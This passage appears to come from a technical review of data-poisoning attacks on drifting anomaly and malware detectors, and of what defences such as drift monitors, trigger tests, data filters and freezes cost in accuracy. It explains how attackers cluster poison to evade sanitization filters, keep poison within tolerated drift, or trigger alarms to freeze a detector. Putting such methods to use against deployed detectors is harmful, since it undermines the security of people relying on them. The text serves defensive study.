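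The retraining was also somewhat artificial because Yang, Lie and Papernot added only poison files to the old training set. If analysts check 500 files a month, 4,000 poison files would take them eight months, so the rough check that the study assumes for new training files must be much quicker than a proper inspection.

The experiments do not measure performance on clean data. They give no false positive rate for the retrained classifier and do not show whether the retrained drift detector still ranks ordinary files sensibly. If the autoencoder moves files with the trigger outward, it might also move clean files that resemble them, which would then take up places on the analysts' list.

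The experiments also don't test whether the drift detector can tell an attack from the ordinary evolution of malware. CADE and Transcendent put samples from both on the same list. An analyst who finds a malicious program there will block it, but can't tell from its position on the list that someone has poisoned the training set.

### The price of checking more files

Raising k makes the attack harder because a malicious file has to look more ordinary to stay off the list. The main drawback is that analysts spend more time checking files. A harmless file on the list need not become a false positive, because an analyst can clear it. But if the operator holds every listed file until someone has checked it, honest developers have to wait.

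If each check takes ten minutes, analysts spend 33 hours a month on the list when k is 200 and 83 hours when k is 500. The Androzoo test month had 4,103 files, of which 406 were malicious. A list of 500 would have covered 12% of the files, and even a perfect ranking would have put 94 harmless files on it. If the classifier had already caught 90% of the malware, the analysts would have had about 41 malicious files left to find in 500 checks.

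Barbero and colleagues set a limit in advance on the number of files for review, tuning Transcendent to set aside less than 15% of files, or about 20 a day. As the malware changed, Transcendent set aside an average of 26 a day over the test period. They compare this with an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day, which suggests that the workload is manageable.

But their dataset contained only about 140 apps a day. Chen and colleagues mention that an antivirus vendor can receive hundreds of thousands of new samples daily. At 200,000 a day, 15% would be 30,000 files, and 80 checks would cover 0.04% of what arrived, so an analyst would see a malicious file only if it were among the strangest 0.04%. The protection from a given k therefore depends on the volume of files, and the results for k = 500 are probably much better than a large vendor could expect from 500 checks a month.

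Better selection of the files to label can reduce this labour. In one setting, Chen and colleagues matched the performance of earlier methods with an eighth of the labels. *CITADEL* (2025), a system for detecting Android malware with few labels, notes that malware often changes abruptly, which limits selection methods that assume gradual change.

As with the bank's payment checks, an attacker could also use up the analysts' time by submitting strange but harmless files. Yang, Lie and Papernot did not test this, because they took the cut-off for the top 500 from a month of unpoisoned files. If 500 such harmless files filled the list, the attacker's malware would escape review even if it looked fairly unusual. Raising k to 1,000 would help only until the attacker submitted another 500.

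### Telling a backdoor from a new program

Analysts could use their time better if they knew why a file was on the list. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) tried to separate files that carry an attacker's trigger from files that are merely new. Their method looks for a backdoor that the model has already learned, whereas Korycki and Krawczyk's detector deals with injected drift in labelled streams.

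Like Bhargava's defences, the method looks for verdicts that change easily. The operator replaces some of a file's most important features with values from a randomly chosen file of the opposite class, runs the altered file through the model, and repeats this many times. He then calculates

change = |s₁ − s₀| / |s₀| × 100%,

where s₀ is the model's raw malware score for the original file and s₁ is the average score for the altered versions. A positive score means that the model considers the file malicious. Suppose a piece of malware with the trigger scores −4, so the model accepts it. The replacements destroy the trigger, and the average score rises to +5, a change of 225%. A new but harmless program has no trigger to destroy, so its score should change less.

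Yudin and colleagues first tested this on network traffic from ordinary applications and from botnets (groups of hijacked computers). They simulated drift by leaving one application or botnet out of the training data, and they put a trigger in 5% of the harmless training samples. Of 12 poisoned models, they kept the eight on which the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time.

One of these models left out Gmail. Replacing 100 features changed the scores of poisoned samples by about 225%, those of Gmail traffic by about 150%, and those of familiar traffic by 25% to 75%. When the botnet Tinba was left out instead, the poisoned samples still stood out clearly, but Tinba traffic looked the same as familiar traffic. This doesn't make the method worse at keeping poison out, but it means the operator can't use it to detect that the traffic has drifted.

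The best threshold for calling a sample poisoned was a change of 140% to 160%, which is about the average for Gmail. An operator who applied it at the same level of noise might reject around half of the new Gmail traffic as poison. Dividing by the original score also risks false alarms, because a harmless file that the model was unsure about can move from −0.5 to +0.5, a change of 200%.

Older methods did worse. DUBIOUS, which also adds noise but was not designed for drift, caught 96% of the poisoned traffic samples. However, it misclassified 32% of all samples, mostly by rejecting harmless traffic. If half of the samples were poisoned, it must have rejected about 60% of the harmless ones. On Gmail traffic that was new to the model, it misclassified 72% of samples.

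Yudin and colleagues also tested their own method on 152,188 Android apps. They put a trigger in 2% of the training data and used malware from rare families to represent drift. Poisoned apps again changed most as the noise increased, followed by the rare malware. CADE's designers had never claimed that distance from a class centre could separate these two groups, and it could not do so here, because CADE's autoencoder scattered both across the same space.

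The poisoned models correctly classified 97.2% to 99.5% of clean network samples and 98.4% to 99.99% of clean Android apps, which shows that the backdoors did little visible harm to ordinary performance. These figures were measured without the noise test, so they leave out the clean samples it wrongly rejects. Those errors are reported only within a combined score, the detection rate minus the highest false positive rate for any clean class. A defence that catches 95% of poison and rejects 25% of one honest application's traffic gets the same score as one that catches 70% of poison and rejects no clean traffic.

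Yudin and colleagues also did not run the test on a model without a backdoor, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

The method may also come too late to keep poison out of the training set. It works only once the model has learned the trigger, so it can't recognise the first poison files an attacker submits. It may miss those submitted for retraining too, because they are harmless programs with correct labels, and destroying the trigger in one may hardly change the model's prediction. The method seems better suited to stopping the malware that later uses the backdoor.

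## Why a poisoning alarm costs accuracy

Most of the defences described so far either lost some accuracy or left the loss unmeasured. Particular designs may explain some of the loss, but there is also a general limit. When honest data change over time, an attacker can produce data that an honest change could also have produced, and no test of the data alone can tell whether they came from an attack. The operator must then either miss those attacks or respond to false alarms, and every response makes the detector somewhat worse at detecting anomalies.

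### Poison that looks like tolerable drift

The argument needs a measure of how far a distribution has moved. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions U and V give to the same event A:

TV(U, V) = max |U(A) − V(A)|, over all events A.

Suppose 30% of a cardholder's payments are under 20 euros, 50% are between 20 and 60, and 20% are over 60. After she moves, the shares are 26%, 49% and 25%. The largest change in any event's probability is the rise of 5 percentage points for "over 60 euros", so the total variation distance is 0.05.

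None of the studies discussed here states the following argument, but it needs little more than this definition:

1. The operator must tolerate honest drift up to a distance δ from the reference distribution D₀. For any distribution within that distance, the alarm may sound on at most a share α of checks.
2. If the poison share is p and the poison points follow a distribution Q, the probability of any event A changes by p × (Q(A) − D₀(A)). The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the poison moves the distribution by at most p.
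3. If p is no larger than δ, the poisoned distribution is one that the operator must tolerate. The alarm therefore sounds on at most a share α of checks during the attack.

So the detection rate can't exceed the permitted false-alarm rate. Suppose a bank tolerates drift of up to 5% and permits false alarms on 2% of checks. An attacker who poisons 5% of the data sets off the alarm on at most 2% of checks, whatever test the bank uses. With 700 normal points, 5% is about 37 poison points. Bhargava's attacks on the local outlier factor and the one-class support vector machine needed about eight and four points respectively, while the attack on DBSCAN needed 42, just over the limit.

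The attacker can often poison more than 5% of the data. If the poison overlaps with normal data, so that Q is only 0.5 from D₀, poisoning 10% of the data moves the distribution by only 5%. If the operator renews the reference every month, the attacker can move the data by up to another 5% each month.

Attacks slightly above the tolerance are also hard to detect, because samples vary by chance. Suppose the operator knows exactly where the poison will lie, and no normal points lie there unless the honest data drift. In a training set of 700 points, tolerable drift could put an average of 35 points in that region. To keep false alarms at about 2%, the operator must set the alarm at 47 or 48 points. An attack would then have to average about 56 points, or 8% of the training set, for the alarm to detect it 90% of the time.

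An operator who doesn't know where to look needs far more data. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (2021) reports that checking whether data are spread evenly over n categories takes a number of samples roughly proportional to √n, if the test may react to any departure. A test that must tolerate small departures needs more. In *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021), the number of extra samples depends on ε₁/ε₂², where ε₁ is the distance to tolerate and ε₂ the distance to detect. With a tolerance of 5%, this ratio is 1.25 for a shift of 20% and 5 for a shift of 10%. When the ratio is above 1, the number of extra samples grows with its square, so halving the shift that the operator wants to detect multiplies that number by 16.

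Wang and colleagues published a theorem closely related to this argument. It concerns an adversary who can both insert and remove training points. If two distributions are a distance d apart, the adversary can make N samples from one look exactly like N samples from the other by changing d × N of them on average. They wanted to find how much poison makes a learning task impossible, so they did not apply the theorem to honest drift or to alarms.

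Poisoning can also hide real changes. In *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, Li and Yu (2021) studied how to find real jumps in a mean when an attacker controls a share ε of the data. In the worst case, no method can reliably locate jumps smaller than 2σ√ε, where σ is the standard deviation of the clean data. For payments with a standard deviation of 20 euros and a poison share of 5%, that is about 9 euros. Li and Yu also altered some readings in a Beijing air-pollution series to create a false jump. An existing robust method had found two changes in the original series but found only the false jump in the altered one. Their own method found the same two changes in both.

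### Conditions under which the argument fails

The argument covers only detection, not the damage done by poison that goes undetected. If a poison share of 5% can't do much harm, it hardly matters that the alarm misses it. Kloft and Laskov's limit implies that a steady share of 5% hardly moves a running mean, but that share is several times what Bhargava's attacker needed to hide an anomaly from a one-class support vector machine. An operator who expects a lot of legitimate drift therefore has good reason to choose a detector that small amounts of poison can't move far.

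The argument also depends on honest drift, so it is compatible with *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025), which claims to prove that any poisoning that works is detectable. That proof assumes that the data source was once clean and that the clean samples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the samples is equally probable. A cardholder's payments are not exchangeable if they rise over the year. When the clean samples are exchangeable, there is no drift to tolerate, so δ is 0 and the argument above rules nothing out. The paper guarantees only a test that does better than guessing, although the test's error rates on two image datasets were close to those of the best existing method.

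Esfandiari and colleagues themselves doubt that monitoring concept drift is the right defence, because many attacks don't change a model's performance in validation.

An operator can also use information that the distribution doesn't contain.

A dataset's distribution can be the same whether one attacker or a thousand customers sent the unusual points. F-Secure's EE-detection took the source of the data into account by judging each computer's contribution separately. This helps less if the attacker controls many accounts, and Esfandiari and colleagues note that standard security procedures don't cover insiders or people who fake their credentials.

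*ASSET* (2023) describes a method that lowers a model's loss on a small, trusted clean set while raising it on the whole training set. Clean training points resemble the clean set, so the two effects roughly cancel out for them. Poison points are subject only to the increase in loss, which makes them stand out.

This works if the clean set and the honest training data come from the same distribution. After honest drift, an old clean set no longer matches the new honest data, and new honest points would presumably stand out along with the poisoned ones. The operator therefore needs a fair number of recently verified points. Suppose 20% of honest payments are over 60 euros. If 5% of the training data is poison, all of it above that amount, the figure rises to 24%. An estimate from 400 verified payments has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so the 4-point difference is only just noticeable.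 With 1% poison, the difference is 0.8 points, and the operator would need about 10,000 verified payments to detect it equally well.

Some filters use each data point's arrival date. An early one, by Gabriela Cretu and colleagues, assumes that in a long enough training period, an attack appears only in short stretches. The boiling-frog attack violates this assumption and the similar one made by Korycki and Krawczyk.

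The argument is too pessimistic in assuming that honest drift could produce any distribution within δ, because an attack can have a known structure that distinguishes it. For example, Bhargava's perturbation test checks for narrow strips, which honest data rarely form.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that defences against backdoors can't avoid making assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in a standard image dataset and left the labels correct. A classifier trained on these pictures tended to label any picture containing a hat as a cat. The hats worked as a trigger, but they are also a plausible feature of real photographs. Adding a tennis ball to a picture had a similar effect on a classifier trained on the unaltered dataset. Without such an assumption, a defender has no basis for removing the hats and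 keeping the tennis balls.

One proposed defense assumes that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model, measured by how much one more example of it changes the model's output. If another feature were stronger, the attacker would have done better to use that one. This assumption is sensible for an attacker who wants maximum effect, but a legitimate new pattern in a changing stream might also have a strong effect, and the method would then remove it.

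### Freezing the detector

When the alarm sounds, the operator can stop retraining until someone has investigated the cause. This keeps out further poisoned data, but the detector goes out of date.

The harm depends on how long the detector is frozen. Suppose honest payments follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 euros and a standard deviation of 20, and the bank flags anything above 100 euros. It wrongly flags about 13 of every 10,000 honest payments. If the honest mean then rises by 1 euro a week while the limit stays at 100, the bank wrongly flags 16 per 10,000 after one week, 94 after 13 weeks and 446 after 26. A detector that kept learning would stay close to 13. A week's freeze therefore adds few false alarms, but a freeze of several months could do more harm than many attacks. The performance of the Android malware classifier that Chen and colleagues left without updates declined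 over a similar timescale.

Freezing also doesn't remove the poison that the detector has already learned. To remove it, the operator has to restore a version from before the attack, which is even older than the frozen one, and may not know when the attack began.

An attacker can exploit this response to stop the detector from adapting whenever he likes, by sending crude poison that is certain to set off the alarm. For example, a fraud ring that is about to start using gift cards could freeze the detector first so that it doesn't learn the new pattern.

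### Filtering the training data

Instead of stopping all updates, the operator can remove suspicious points and train on the rest, which researchers call data sanitization. This lowers the detector's accuracy when it also removes legitimate but unusual points.

In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) use a filter that learns what normal points look like from a trusted set, then removes new points that lie too far from that set. They tried five ways of scoring the points, including the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, a one-class support vector machine and the local outlier factor. The operator sets the cut-off to keep 90%, 95% or 99% of genuine points.

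They tested the filters on a linear spam classifier trained on 200 emails and on another, trained on 800 images, that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. The attacker chose poison points to raise the classifier's error as much as possible, without taking the filter into account. The table shows the share of test examples each classifier got wrong, with the range across all filters and cut-offs.

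| Dataset | No attack, no filter | No attack, filter | 20% poison, no filter | 20% poison, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 11.2% | 11.1–11.9% | 19.5% | 11.1–13.7% |
| Digits | 3.7% | 3.8–4.9% | 39.1% | 7.0–15.5% |

These are some of the few measurements of how much a defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack, and the reduction was small. On the spam data, it was less than the variation between random splits of the dataset. The filters removed most of the damage from attacks, so on this evidence an operator who expects such attacks should use a filter.

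With the local outlier factor on the digits, the error rose as the operator made the filter stricter and removed more points, both with and without poison.

| Genuine points kept | Error without an attack | Error with 20% poison |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| 95% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 4.9% | 15.5% |

The results with poison varied a lot between splits, so the exact figures are uncertain. One possible explanation is that the stricter filter removed more clean points but not much more poison, which gave the remaining poison more weight.

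There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The trusted set was as large as the training set (200 emails in one case and 800 images in the other). An operator with that many trusted, labelled examples could train the classifier on those alone and avoid the poison. The attack was also easy to filter because its points lay far from the genuine ones. When Paudice and colleagues instead flipped the labels of 20% of the spam data at random, the error was 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with one. The filter repaired a little under half of the damage, compared with about 95% of the damage from the stronger but more conspicuous attack.

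Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed poison to pass the filters. Their strongest attack on a linear spam classifier works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker looks for a version of the classifier that gets many test emails wrong but still fits the training data fairly well.
2. He searches for poison points that would pull the real classifier towards that version, and considers only points that the filters would accept.
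3. He puts the points in a few tight groups. A filter that looks for isolated points then finds nothing unusual, because every poison point has close neighbours.

They prove that, for this kind of classifier, an attacker can do just as much damage by placing all the poisoned points at only two locations, one for each class, provided the filters accept a fixed convex region.

The operator had five filters, tested one at a time, and each removed 5% of the training data from each class. The attack added 3% poison, or about 124 points to 4,137 emails. On 1,035 test emails, the classifier's error rose from 2.9% (30 errors) with no attack or filter to 23.7% (about 245 errors) under attack with the best filter. On a set of film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%.

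The filters would have removed about 213 emails from the enlarged training set, more than the number of poison points. If the poison passed as intended, nearly all of those emails were honest, and the operator would have lost a twentieth of the data for very little protection. The comparison doesn't show how much this loss alone reduces accuracy, because the 2.9% comes from a classifier trained without a filter.

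The attacker in this experiment had the considerable advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test emails and how the operator trained the classifier. Without the test emails, the same attack reached 19.0%, which is still severe. The spam result shows that results against an attacker who ignores the filter are a poor guide to results against one who takes it into account. It doesn't show that filters generally fail, because some other datasets, including handwritten 1s and 7s, were much harder to attack.

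### What happens to rare but normal data

An average error rate can hide the effect of filtering on uncommon honest behaviour. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training payments are annual insurance premiums, much larger than the rest. A filter that removes the most unusual 5% removes 50 payments, which may include all 20 premiums. The detector then flags every premium, but its false positive rate rises by only 2 percentage points. EE-detection had a similar effect on a few unusual servers.

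Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features that matter for accuracy occur in only a few training examples. This also limits defences that remove no training data, such as dividing the data among many models and taking a majority vote, so that each poison point can influence only one model. If the operator divides the 1,000 payments at random among 100 models, about 82 models receive no insurance premiums, so the majority will probably flag premiums.

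Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about voting. They conjecture that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, any defence can tolerate poison in at most roughly 1/n of the training data, and that voting comes close to this limit when each model learns from few examples. By training the models on altered copies of images as well as the originals, they doubled the number of poison points the method could provably withstand on one dataset and tripled it on another, without losing accuracy. So robustness and accuracy can improve together when a model learns more from each example. It is less clear that this would help a detector with behaviour that appears only a few times.

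Repeated filtering can do more damage than a single round. Suppose honest data follow a normal distribution and the operator removes everything more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, which is 5% of the data. The remaining points have a smaller standard deviation. If the operator uses it to set the cut-off for next month's data, the filter removes 9% of the honest points, then 11% the month after, and eventually about 18% each month. The operator can avoid this by always removing a fixed percentage or by correcting for the points already removed. But a detector that retrains only on the data it last accepted may narrow in this way even without an attack.

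### Tightening the boundary

The operator can also make the detector stricter. Poison points then have to lie closer to normal data, so each one has less effect, but the detector produces more false positives.

Suppose the bank lowers the limit for the card with a window of 50 payments from 60 euros above the mean to 50. With the same normal distribution as before, it wrongly flags 62 of every 10,000 honest payments instead of 13, nearly five times as many. The thief who always pays exactly the limit now starts from 90 euros instead of 100 and raises the limit more slowly, so he needs 20 payments instead of ten to raise it to about 113 euros.

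The trade-off between detecting poison and accuracy would differ for other detectors and other data. If few legitimate payments lie near the boundary, the operator can tighten it with little loss of accuracy. But attackers tend to put poison near the boundary, so the operator usually has to tighten it where unusual but legitimate payments also lie.

A stricter boundary causes extra false positives immediately, but unlike a freeze, it doesn't reduce accuracy further simply because time passes. The extra false positives become permanent if the operator is afraid to relax the boundary again after an unexplained alarm.

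### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

These costs would matter less if the alarm usually sounded during an attack. In an invented example, an operator checks the data once a day. The false-alarm rate is 2%, the alarm catches 90% of attacks, and there is an attack on one day in 1,000. Over 1,000 days, the operator can expect 0.9 true alarms and 999 × 0.02, or about 20, false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

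0.9 / (0.9 + 19.98) = 4.3%.

If each alarm freezes the detector for a week, the detector will be frozen for up to 146 of the 1,000 days. Only about six of those days will result from alarms about a real attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%, or roughly one false alarm every three years.

The result depends heavily on how common attacks are, which nobody has good figures for. With an attack on one day in 100, 31% of alarms would be real, and an operator might reasonably act on each of them. A hospital or a power station might accept even 20 false alarms to stop one attack that could do serious harm, especially if checking an alarm takes an hour and doesn't require freezing anything.

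Waiting for a second alarm before responding removes false alarms caused by chance but does little about those caused by real changes, because legitimate drift usually lasts. When a cardholder has moved to a more expensive city, her payments are still higher the next day, and the alarm is likely to sound again. If false alarms were independent from one day to the next, two in a row would occur on only 0.04% of days, but lasting drift makes them more common. Checking where the points came from would probably help more, because it adds different information.

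The example also assumed that the alarm catches 90% of attacks. If the attacker keeps the poison within the tolerated drift, the detection rate can't exceed 2%. At that rate, one alarm in 1,000 is real, which is no better than picking days at random.

### The experiments compared

The table lists what the main experiments measured. Several of the accuracy losses come from tests on poisoned data, so they may differ from the loss when there is no attack.

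| Defence | Signal watched | Attack caught | Cost measured | Cost left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhargava, DBSCAN | Points that leave the cluster after a small shift | No separate detection rate | False positive rate up from 2.0% to 3.5%, on poisoned data | Clean-data performance |
| Bhargava, local outlier factor | Scores that change when a few neighbours change | 72% of hidden anomalies | None | False positive rate |
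| Bhargava, one-class support vector machine | Votes of detectors trained on uneven samples | 78% of hidden anomalies | False positive rate up from 1.3% to 3.2%, on poisoned data | Clean-data performance |
| Nelson, ANTIDOTE | None; it uses statistics that resist extreme points | About half as many missed floods | Slightly lower AUC on clean data | Effect of lasting honest drift |
| Kloft and Laskov, halted updates | False positive rate | Hardest attack blocked at a 14% poison share | About 1.4% of small clean samples exceed a 0.5% limit | Halts caused by honest drift |
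| Korycki and Krawczyk, RRBM-DD | Trend in reconstruction error | Best robustness score on all 12 streams | None | Delay in accepting real drift; false-alarm rate |
| Nwokoye and colleagues, EDDM | Drift in the classifier's output | About as many signals on clean data as on poisoned data | 41 and 52 signals in two clean-data tests | Effect of responding to the signals |
| Marchal and colleagues, EE-detection | Each computer's share of rare launches | All 1,000 poisoned contributions in each of ten tests | 0.05–0.2% of contributions rejected per day | False positives on the rejected computers |
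| Yang, Lie and Papernot, CADE and Transcendent | How badly a file fits the training data | More poison sometimes made the attack less successful | None | False positive rate after retraining |
| Paudice and colleagues, filters | Distance from trusted data | Spam error of 11.1–13.7% instead of 19.5% | Spam error between 0.1 points lower and 0.7 higher on clean data | Effect on rare normal emails |
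| Koh and colleagues, filters | Five measures of how unusual a point is | Spam error still 23.7% with the best filter | 5% of each class removed | Error caused by the filter alone |
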